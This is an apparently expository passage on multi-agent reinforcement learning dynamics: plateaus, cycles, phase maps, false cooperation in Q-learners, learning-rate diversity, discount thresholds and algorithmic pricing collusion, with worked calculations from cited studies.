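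Lowering exploration might sometimes cause a jump by itself. Kianercy and Galstyan show that when two agents explore at different rates, some games with only one Nash equilibrium can have additional fixed points at intermediate exploration temperatures. These extra points vanish once both temperatures are low enough, so agents that had settled at one would have to leave it as the temperatures fell.

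### Lingering at a boundary

A group of agents can also pause and then change quickly while every setting stays fixed. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives an example with two agents in an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. Cooperating lowers an agent's immediate reward by 2. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a prosperous environment becomes degraded in the next step. While the environment is degraded, both agents get −5 per step, and the chance of recovery is only 1% per step.

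With a discount factor of 0.75, both full cooperation and full defection are stable. Barfuss started one agent at 95% cooperation and varied the other's starting point. The pair ended up always defecting when the second agent started at 16.47584% cooperation, and always cooperating when it started at 16.47587%. In both runs, the agents first approached an unstable fixed point, where each cooperates about 61% of the time, and stayed near it before moving toward full defection or full cooperation. Learning took about ten times as long as it did from a start near full cooperation.

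This produces a plateau followed by a transition, without any schedule or new skill. The closer the agents come to the unstable point, the longer they stay near it, because the speed at which they move away is proportional to their distance from it. The calculation averages over everything the agents might do, which removes chance. In a real run, random rewards would push the pair to one side or the other, so runs with the same settings could leave the plateau at different times and end in opposite outcomes. Something similar may explain why some of the reputation learners that Zhao and colleagues studied near a critical temptation ended up cooperating and others did not.

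Barfuss then varied the discount factor while the agents kept learning. As it rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in small steps, the agents defected until about 0.83 and then switched to cooperation. As it fell again, they kept cooperating until about 0.71. Between those values, the agents' behaviour depended on which setting they had come from, which a final result alone would not show. The agents had to keep exploring throughout, because an agent that has almost stopped choosing an action can barely learn to use it again.

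### When learning does not settle

Agents whose interests conflict may never reach a fixed point and may instead approach a *limit cycle*, a closed loop of policies that they repeat indefinitely. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that this cannot happen in a game between two agents with two actions each if both use Boltzmann exploration with a temperature above zero, because the region of policies the pair can be in steadily shrinks. They suggest that the limit cycles reported in an earlier study were actually slow convergence. Leonardos and Piliouras prove convergence for games of any size, provided that a single function tracks what every agent gains by changing its action.

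More memory makes the behaviour less predictable. In a prisoner's dilemma where agents remember the previous round, Barfuss found that agents from 3 of 500 random starting points had not reached a fixed point after 2,500 updates. Some of these may have been converging slowly, but the result shows that nearly all starts in this game settle.

Neural networks add complications that the equation leaves out. Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on matching pennies with Boltzmann exploration, and the agents moved in widening cycles, although the equation predicts that they spiral inward to a single fixed point. The agents learned with noisy gradient steps and delayed copies of their networks, so the proof did not apply to them.

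For systems like these, Rudd-Jones and colleagues measure the training record itself. Besides the recurrence plots described earlier, they use three quantities, which they calculate from the agents' parameters late in training. One is the overall spread of the parameters, which is small if the agents have settled. Another is the *Lyapunov exponent* λ, the rate at which two nearly identical states of the system move apart:

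distance after h updates ≈ starting distance · exp(λh)

A negative exponent means that small differences die out, and a value near zero suggests a cycle or neutral stability. A positive exponent suggests *chaos*, in which tiny differences grow until the course of learning is unpredictable. The *correlation dimension* describes the shape of the region the system keeps visiting. It is 0 for a point and 1 for a loop, and a fractional value above 1 suggests chaos.

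| Game | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Three agents covering landmarks | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |

The figures are means over eight seeds. Matching pennies clearly differs from the other games, but the numbers alone aren't enough to identify its kind of motion. On the scale above, its exponent of 0.039 and dimension of 1.15 both point to chaos, while Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret them as signs of cycling. Random noise in learning also drives neighbouring states apart, so the exponent can be positive without chaos. The regularly spaced diagonals in the recurrence plot are better evidence for a cycle. The prisoner's dilemma has a dimension of 0.44, not 0, although its agents appear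 to have settled.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues discard the early part of each run before calculating these values. The results therefore describe the agents' long-run behaviour, and would be the same however many earlier stages the agents went through. Applying the same measurements to successive windows of a run could show when cycling begins, but each window would have to be long enough to contain several cycles.

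### Phase maps of larger groups

Phase maps extend this kind of analysis to larger groups. Yamaguchi's map of goal-seeking agents, described earlier, rests on 50 seeds for each of its 19 settings. One axis of the resulting classification is the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. The other is a stability index,

S = 1 − v / v_max

where v is the variance of the errors in the agents' value estimates, and v_max is the largest variance in any of the 19 conditions.

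Yamaguchi uses the index to capture *kernel drift*, the amount by which other agents' updates change the transition probabilities that one agent faces. Kernel drift is therefore a measure of the moving-target problem. The variance of value errors measures kernel drift only indirectly, since those errors also depend on the rewards and on how well the network has learned.

On the map, coordinated groups appear on small, sparse grids and jammed groups on large or crowded ones, with the fragile regime in between. The cutoff for each axis is the 60th percentile of the same 19 results, so about 40% of conditions (seven or eight) will lie above it however well or badly the agents do. Adding more crowded grids to the experiment would lower the cutoff for success and could move a condition to another regime even though its agents had not changed.

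The boundaries come from a second formula, which gives each condition's distance from the point where the two cutoffs meet. Conditions closer than about 0.4 count as fragile. The formula ignores direction, so very good and very bad conditions both get large distances. If results range from well above the cutoffs to well below them, a band of small distances will appear between the extremes, with an edge on each side. The "double ridge" on the map is therefore partly a product of the formula. An absolute criterion, such as success in at least 90% of episodes, would make a more convincing boundary.

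Like other pass-or-fail scores, the success measure can make a change look more abrupt than it is, because the whole group fails if one agent doesn't reach the goal. If each agent independently reaches the goal 95% of the time, a pair succeeds in 90% of episodes, a group of 18 in 40%, and a group of 128 almost never. These are the group sizes on the sparsest 8-by-8 and 24-by-24 grids and on a 32-by-32 grid at one-eighth density. Plotting the share of agents that arrive would show how much of the collapse is a real loss of coordination.

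The stability axis is also doubtful. According to Yamaguchi's main text, stability falls as the grid gets larger, but in the appendix the error variance is larger on small grids and often nearly flat on large ones, which would mean the opposite. Until someone resolves this, the success rates are better evidence than the index.

Yamaguchi also tested whether drift causes the regimes. All agents share one network and one store of experience, but each receives an identifying number that lets it behave differently from the rest. Without these numbers, success no longer varied with crowding and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the drift. But even without the numbers, the shared policy changes during training, so the agents' chances of moving through the grid still change. The test therefore shows that telling agents apart matters for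 coordination, but not that drift causes the regimes.

### Crossing a threshold in a public goods game

*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) shows a clearer boundary. Its 40,000 agents sit on a grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five. A cooperator contributes 1 to the pot of each of its groups. The game multiplies each pot by a factor r and divides it equally among the five members. Each agent also receives a reward for cooperation in its immediate neighbourhood, including its own cooperation.

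In one set of experiments, every agent began as a defector. At r = 4.7, cooperation spread to the whole grid before iteration 90, while at r = 4.1 it never became established. Starting with half the agents cooperating, in one block or scattered at random, led to the same two outcomes. In a separate comparison with 50 runs at each value of r, all runs ended in defection below 4.4 and in cooperation at 4.4 and above.

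The payoffs explain most of this. An agent that cooperates gets back r/5 of each contribution, so its net gain over five groups is r − 5. With the weight that Yang and colleagues chose, its own cooperation also earns it 0.75 in additional reward. Cooperating therefore increases an individual agent's total reward whenever r exceeds 4.25, so the agents face a social dilemma at 4.1 but not at 4.7. Without the additional reward, the threshold should be 5, which matches the experimental results.

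The agents that "escaped" defection had not first learned to defect. Their previous actions were all defections, but their network started with random weights, so they cooperated some of the time from the first iteration. The existing runs suggest that each side of the threshold has a single outcome, but they don't test policies that have already learned to defect. A stricter test would be to train a population at r = 4.1 until it had learned to defect, then raise r to 4.7 without resetting the network. If the agents kept defecting, the game would have hysteresis like that of Barfuss's agents.

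### Predicting the course of a network of learners

In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen calculate how large populations of Boltzmann Q-learners reach their outcomes when each agent plays with its neighbours on a network. Tracking every agent exactly is impractical, because an agent's rewards depend on its neighbours, whose behaviour depends on their own neighbours, and so on. Geng and colleagues simplify the problem with a *pair approximation*, which assumes that whatever lies beyond an agent's neighbour depends only on that neighbour, and not also on the agent itself.

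One test of the theory used 100 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma with a rich and a poor state. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 5 in the rich state or 1.2 in the poor one. The next state is rich with probability 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.3 otherwise. The agents learned to cooperate in both states, and the predicted course of learning closely matched the average of ten simulations.

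If an agent's partner always cooperates, defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers its probability of reaching the rich state next by 0.5. The rich state is worth 3.8 more than the poor one, so with a discount factor of 0.8 the expected future loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.52, which is larger than the immediate gain. When Geng and colleagues made the two states equally poor, this loss disappeared and so did cooperation.

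The analysis also assumes that, with a small learning rate, the mixture of rich and poor states settles almost at once while policies change slowly. An abrupt change in a population's behaviour over hundreds of updates would then have to come from learning, not from a delay in the environment. This approximation works well for learning rates below about 0.001. In this limit the equation has no random term, so every run with the same starting point follows the same path. The equation therefore can't describe transitions that depend on a random fluctuation, or metastable cooperation that ends by chance.

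### What a phase map shows about the order of stages

Most phase maps summarise the end of training. Yamaguchi's map uses the last quarter of each run, about 375 of 1,500 episodes. A similar map for hide-and-seek would show only the last of the game's six stages. A path drawn on the map from one regime to a neighbouring one also doesn't describe how any agent learned.

A map of outcomes can show the order in which they will appear when the setting on one of its axes changes during training. In the matching game, a map of outcomes at different temperatures correctly predicts that a cooling run will go from random play to a convention. This works only if the setting changes slowly compared with learning. It also fails where two outcomes are stable at the same setting, because the result then depends on the direction in which the setting changes. For example, a map drawn from fresh runs at each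 temperature would not show that stag hunters who have switched to hare keep hunting hare after cooling.

Maps also help researchers choose which runs to examine. Near a boundary, learning tends to be slow and small differences between seeds matter most, so plateaus and reversals are more likely. On Yamaguchi's 24-by-24 grid, for example, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Exploration in those runs falls by 2% per episode and reaches its minimum after about 230 episodes, so changes in exploration cannot explain later collapses.

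To find the order of stages, researchers need measurements from within each run. They could draw the same phase map at several points in training, for example after 300, 600 and 1,200 episodes, and check whether individual seeds move between regimes in the same sequence. For small games, they can instead draw a *phase portrait*, which uses arrows to show the direction in which learning moves every possible pair of policies. Its axes show policies rather than the settings shown on a phase map. Following the arrows from a given start shows which behaviour comes first.

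## How long cooperation takes to learn and whether it lasts

A phase portrait shows the order in which behaviours should appear, but not how long each takes in a real run. The durations in the training records vary widely. The table shows when cooperation or coordination appeared in three of the experiments described earlier.

| Game | What appeared | Episodes | Steps per episode | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
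| Apple orchard | the harvest starts to recover | about 1,500 | 1,000 | 1.5 million |
| Partner selection | mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome | about 10,000 | not stated | unknown |
| Partner selection | most games end in mutual cooperation | about 15,000 | not stated | unknown |
| Hide-and-seek | hiders build forts | about 25 million | 240 | 6 billion |
| Hide-and-seek | hiders lock the ramps away | about 110 million | 240 | 26 billion |

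### What the numbers can and cannot be compared with

The forts took about 17,000 times as many episodes to appear as the orchard took to recover, and 4,000 times as many steps. Neither ratio measures how much harder the task is. Each of the twelve agents that Perolat and colleagues trained learned only from its own 1.5 million steps, whereas all the hide-and-seek agents fed their experience into one shared network. If four agents play on average, that network had trained on 24 billion steps by the time the forts appeared, which raises the ratio of steps to 16,000.

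The gap between the two studies is much smaller when measured in rounds of training instead of episodes. In the test of training scale by Baker and colleagues, ramp defence took 132.3 million episodes. They used batches of 640,000 steps, so this is about 200,000 batches, if four agents play on average and the program uses each step once. The partner-selection agents of Anastassacos and colleagues emptied their memories after every episode and trained only on the latest one, so they had about 10,000 rounds of training before mutual cooperation became the most common outcome. Hide-and-seek therefore took 13,000 times as many episodes but only about 20 times as many rounds of training. The second ratio is rough, because a round can contain any number of small adjustments to the network.

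Batch size has no consistent effect on learning time either. In hide-and-seek, agents with small batches did not get as far as ramp defence. But in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that smaller batches led to cooperation sooner when a Q-learner played a Stag Hunt against itself, starting from defection. An average over fewer games is noisier, so it is more likely to push the learner out of defection. According to their approximation, the expected time to reach cooperation grows exponentially with batch size. With their payoffs and learning rate, adding eight games to each batch makes it roughly 150 times as long.

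Ratios within one setup are more informative. In a variant of hide-and-seek, three hiders had to protect food from two seekers. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and to wall them in with boxes. This took 35 billion steps of experience with no penalty for standing near a wall, 70 billion when hiders lost reward for it after the preparation period, and 140 billion when the penalty applied throughout the episode. The fourfold difference can be attributed to the penalty because the rest of the game stayed the same. Dividing the length of one stage of a run by the length of another also removes the units. In the orchard, for example, the tragedy stage lasted about two thirds as long as the naive stage.

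### Several clocks in one run

Part of the difficulty is that an episode count combines processes that run at very different speeds.

| What changes | Over what period | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the game | steps within an episode | an apple grows back |
| An agent's behaviour, with its weights fixed | rounds within an episode | a recurrent network works out whom it is playing |
| An agent's weights or value estimates | updates across many episodes | a Q-learner comes to prefer defection |
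| The make-up of the population | many updates | copies of strong agents replace weak ones |

On a curve with one point per episode, faster recognition of a partner can look like greater willingness to cooperate. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained play 100 rounds per episode. Suppose such an agent defects for 40 rounds while it identifies its partner and then cooperates for the rest, so its cooperation rate is 60%. If later training lets it recognise the partner after 20 rounds, the rate rises to 80%, although the agent treats a partner it has recognised exactly as before. Plotting cooperation against the round number at several checkpoints separates the two changes.

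Modellers usually assume that each timescale is much longer than the one above it in the table. However, even a single agent can learn on several timescales, because it may update its estimate for one action thousands of times as often as its estimate for another. This difference in update rates can make temporary cooperation look permanent.

### Why defection usually comes first

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive a condition for when cooperating benefits an agent. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives its partner a benefit b and loses a smaller amount c. The partner cooperates with probability p after the agent has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected. They call p the partner's reciprocity, q its forgiveness, and the difference r = p − q its degree of reciprocity.

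If the agent cooperates in a share x of rounds, the partner cooperates in a share q + rx. The agent's average payoff is therefore

b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x

Cooperating more often raises the payoff only if br exceeds c, that is, if

r > c/b

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, cooperation is a best reply only if the partner is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. This difference, r, is 1 for tit-for-tat, well above the threshold. Unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection both have r = 0, so the best reply to either is to defect.

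Untrained agents respond to each other at random. Some happen to reciprocate and others do the reverse, so r is zero on average. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that in a population where every combination of p and q is equally common, all agents gain by reducing both, whatever their own strategy. Defection increases an agent's reward immediately against any partner, while cooperation does so only once enough partners have learned to reciprocate. Those partners aren't rewarded for learning to reciprocate until some agents cooperate.

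Anastassacos and colleagues point out that an agent can learn that defecting reduces its later reward only if the consequences appear in the experience it trains on. If others respond by changing their policies a hundred episodes later, the agent can't connect that response to its defection. Partner selection shortens the delay, since fewer agents may pick a defector in the next round.

### Cooperation that only looks settled

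The agents that Goll and colleagues studied have no memory of past rounds, so their degree of reciprocity is always zero and an agent can never gain by cooperating. Yet in one run, two of them cooperated almost every time for about two million steps.

As in the first section, the agents received 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received 0. Each agent kept two value estimates, one per action, and chose between them by the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount factor 0.8. At the start, one agent cooperated with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7.

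After each round, an agent updates only its estimate for the action it has just played. If both agents always cooperate, the estimate for cooperating settles at 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting is worth more, at 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but an agent learns this only by defecting. If its estimate for defecting is still 5, the gap of 10 makes it defect about once in 22,000 steps, and each defection moves the estimate only a hundredth of the way to 17. The estimate therefore needs roughly 200,000 steps to catch up, or about two million if the gap is 12.5. A modest difference in the starting values can thus determine whether false cooperation ends within the experiment.

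When cooperation broke down, the agents entered a stage in which one of them defected nearly all the time. Against a constant defector, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 4, and at this temperature a difference of 1 leads the other agent to cooperate about 27% of the time. With accurate estimates, the defector would cooperate about 22% of the time, but it rarely tries cooperating, so its estimate of what cooperating is worth lags far behind the true value. In another run, starting from cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, the agents reached this stage within a few hundred steps and stayed there until about step 70,000.

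Both runs ended in oscillation. Once the defector starts to cooperate, its partner earns more. The partner is mostly defecting, so its estimate of the value of defecting rises fastest and it stops cooperating. The original defector then earns less from defecting, so it cooperates even more. The two agents have swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

The discount factor determines whether the oscillation persists. The game has a single fixed point, at which both agents cooperate about 23% of the time. Goll and colleagues show that at this temperature the agents settle there if the discount factor is below about 0.75. Above that value, even a slight difference between the agents makes them cycle endlessly. A higher discount factor makes an agent's estimates move further when its partner's behaviour changes. At 0.8, for example, one extra point of reward per round eventually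 adds 5 to the value of both actions. The agent updates its estimate for the action it takes often quickly and its estimate for the other action slowly, so it keeps reacting to behaviour that its partner has already changed.

Two identical agents can't swap roles, so in the model they do reach the fixed point, though it may take an extremely long time. Goll and colleagues give the time from a start at 90% cooperation as 40 million steps in one part of their paper and four billion in another. With a discount factor of 0.97, cooperation lasts longer than any simulation a computer could finish.

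Models that update the estimates for both actions at every step reproduce none of this. They predict that the agents settle within a few hundred steps, whatever the discount factor. Real learners come close to that prediction if they play 1,000 to 10,000 rounds between updates, because each batch contains plenty of both actions. The false cooperation also did not appear when both estimates started at 25, the value of exploiting a cooperator forever. With that starting value, whichever action an agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so the agent keeps trying both.

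The two-million-step figure comes from one run, and the timing varies between runs. The explanation is better supported than the figure, because an equation that extends the older models only by including update frequencies reproduces the sequence. The equation is deterministic, so it can't predict how widely the durations vary.

Optimistic starting values aren't a general cure. Geng and colleagues describe a different kind of false cooperation between two identical Q-learners that pick a random action with probability ε. It exists if

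ε < 1 − √(c/b)

or below 0.29 for b = 2 and c = 1, and here it is the optimistic learners that fall into it. The two switch actions together. Whenever defection comes to look better, both defect, earn almost nothing, and switch back. At ε = 0.01 they rate cooperation higher about 99.5% of the time. With more exploration, an agent more often defects while its partner cooperates, learns what that pays, and the cooperation disappears.

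### Unequal learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents can respond to each other, so they can have a real reason to cooperate. The 2,500 agents start with random values of p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, and the simulations use b = 1 and c = 0.5. At each learning step, every agent plays long matches against all the others and shifts p and q in the direction that most increases its own average payoff. In one simulation, all agents have a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, which gives the same average.

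The population with equal rates ended up defecting permanently, with payoffs close to zero. The population with varied rates moved to *generous tit-for-tat*, in which a player nearly always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and does so about half the time after the other defects. Its members earned almost 0.5 per round, close to the most that a whole group can earn.

Forgiveness (q) collapsed at first in both populations, as expected from the threshold. For a while afterwards, q was at its minimum for every agent and only p still changed noticeably. With equal rates, the outcome was mathematically certain by step 1,900. With varied rates, the agents were still unforgiving at step 4,500, but many of those with high p had moved close to tit-for-tat. Forgiveness then returned in that population within a few hundred steps, first among the strongest reciprocators. By step 5,800, every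 agent had the highest possible p, and average forgiveness was 0.41.

The two populations differed in how much reciprocity survived the collapse. At first, learning lowers p and q together, and fast learners quickly become defectors. Once most of the population defects, learning lowers mainly q. Against a pure defector there is hardly any cooperation to repay, so p has almost no effect on an agent's payoff, and q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that still have a high p at this point therefore lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity. When all agents learn at the same rate, they lose both together.

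A few strong reciprocators can then outweigh many defectors. During the unforgiving interval, a partner with degree of reciprocity r pushes the p of an agent with degree r′ up or down in proportion to

(1 + r)(br − c) / (1 − r·r′)²

If both agents have a degree of 0.9, this comes to about 21, while a defector contributes −0.5. One such partner therefore cancels out 42 defectors, but a partner cancels out fewer than three if both degrees are 0.7. For an agent that already defects, the denominator is 1, and it starts to move back only when about 40% of the population has a degree of 0.9, so the reciprocators recover first and the defectors follow.

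Wolfe and Plotkin tested the explanation by switching the learning rates at the start of the unforgiving interval. The population that had varied rates until then still reached generous tit-for-tat when every member switched to the same low rate, and the one that had equal rates still ended in defection when its members switched to varied rates. So the variation matters because of what it preserves during the collapse, not because it helps with the recovery.

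When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to every update, a population with equal learning rates also reached something like generous tit-for-tat, though an isolated pair of noisy learners still defected. Varied learning rates cannot create reciprocity in a population that starts without any, and when the benefits of cooperation were lower relative to its costs, some populations defected however much their rates varied. Unlike agents that learn by trial and error, the agents in this model also know the exact slope of their payoff against all 2,499 others.

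Geng and colleagues saw the same order of strategies in a different kind of learner, which chooses among 100 ready-made ways of responding to a partner. From a random start, the population went through defection and tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat. It then began to cycle through unconditional cooperation and reversed tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle, so it can remain high while the population's strategies keep changing.

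### How much the future has to matter

Geng and colleagues derive the minimum weight that agents able to respond to the past must give future rewards for cooperation to be stable. The discount factor is γ, and the examples use the payoffs from the paper's simulations.

| What connects an action to later rewards | Cooperation is stable if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents remember the last round and play Pavlov | γ > c/(b − c) | b = 5, c = 1: γ above 0.25 |
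| Partners see a good or bad reputation with probability v | γv > c/b | v = 0.9: γ above 0.22 |
| Defection turns a rich environment, with benefit b₁, into a poor one, with benefit b₂ | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2: γ above 0.33 |

The first condition comes from comparing a single defection with continued cooperation. Pavlov responds to a lone defection with one round of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. Over those two rounds, a defector earns b and then nothing, while a cooperator earns b − c and then γ(b − c) after discounting. Cooperating is better if (b − c)(1 + γ) exceeds b, which rearranges to the condition in the table. If b is only twice c, γ would have to exceed 1, so Pavlov can't sustain cooperation.

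Group size also affects whether cooperation is stable. In a public goods game with k players, the pot is multiplied by r₁ in a rich environment and r₂ in a poor one, and each defector makes the poor one more likely. Cooperation is stable if k is below r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂) and γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1. With r₁ = 2.8, r₂ = 1.2 and γ close to 1, cooperation is stable in groups of up to four.

These results seem to contradict Goll and colleagues, who found that a higher discount factor destabilises learning. The results differ because, in the games in the table, an agent's action changes what it will face later, through its partner's memory, its reputation or the environment. Goll's agents have no such link between rounds and play the same game each time, so a higher discount factor only magnifies their value estimates. Valuing future rewards supports cooperation only if an agent's current actions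 can affect what happens to it later.

Agents also have to reach a stable outcome through learning. In simulations that began with defection, Geng and colleagues found that agents learned Pavlov, cooperation based on reputation, and cooperation in both environments. They averaged 100 runs of each with γ at 0.999, which is far above the thresholds, so the runs don't show what happens near them. More patient agents also take longer to learn. If an agent keeps taking the same action, its estimate takes on the order of 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates to settle, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, that is 20 updates at γ = 0.5 and 10,000 at γ = 0.999.

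### Learned collusion in pricing

Cooperation among sellers is collusion, which raises prices for buyers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied Q-learning programs that set prices in a simulated market and could remember recent prices. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Their cooperation therefore had the reciprocity that Goll's agents lack.

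Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of pricing periods. If the programs changed their prices once a day, 500,000 periods would last almost 1,400 years, and at one change per minute, a little under a year. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) concluded that such results give no immediate reason for alarm, and slow learning is one of the main objections. The usual reply is that sellers can train their programs in simulation before using them. This would remove most of the delay, but only if programs that trained against other rivals still collude when they meet.

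Another dispute concerns which estimates a program updates. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices were much more competitive when programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. The same design choice produced false cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A high price alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and how a program responds to undercutting is a better test.

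### Telling lasting cooperation from passing cooperation

Training for longer can test whether cooperation lasts, but total steps are a poor measure of how long is enough. In Goll's example, widening the gap between the two estimates by 2.5 made the wait ten times as long, so doubling the length of a run may reveal nothing. Counting how often each agent has tried defecting while its partner cooperated is more useful. With a learning rate of 0.01, an estimate needs about 100 such trials to move most of the way to its true value. Goll and colleagues also recommend watching every variable, not only the policy. During false cooperation, the policy looks flat while the estimate for defecting slowly rises.

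Disturbing the agents can show much sooner whether their cooperation is stable. Generous tit-for-tat is a delicate case because its degree of reciprocity is exactly c/b, so a partner earns the same whatever it does. Wolfe and Plotkin raised every agent's forgiveness by one part in a million. Agents with equal learning rates then drifted into defection, and the researchers prove that these agents could not have recovered. Agents with varied rates also left the equilibrium but later returned. In 500 simulations of each kind, with random disturbances to populations of 250, agents with varied rates always recovered high reciprocity and those with equal rates never did. Because cooperation fell at first in both cases, observation should continue beyond the initial fall.

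Wolfe and Plotkin displaced existing agents but did not add a new agent that always defects, which would disturb the population permanently. Their formulas suggest that if one such agent joined a population of about 2,500 that otherwise shared a single strategy, forgiveness would settle near 0.44 instead of 0.50, and the others would keep cooperating with one another. If a tenth of the population always defected, forgiveness would fall to about 0.06. A newcomer that learns might be more dangerous, since it could find out how much defection the others tolerate.

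Turning exploration off helps show whether a change in behaviour is real, but it is a poor test of whether the change will last. Both kinds of false cooperation would pass. Goll's agents would cooperate in every round, and the identical learners of Geng and colleagues almost certainly would too, because freezing a policy also stops the learning that would eventually end the cooperation. A more revealing test is to keep the agents learning and raise exploration for a while. If they cooperate only because they have rarely tried defecting, the extra trials should end the cooperation quickly. Real reciprocity should survive a moderate increase, although accidental defections will reduce cooperation while the increase lasts. Cooperation should therefore be measured after exploration has returned to normal and the agents have had time to recover.
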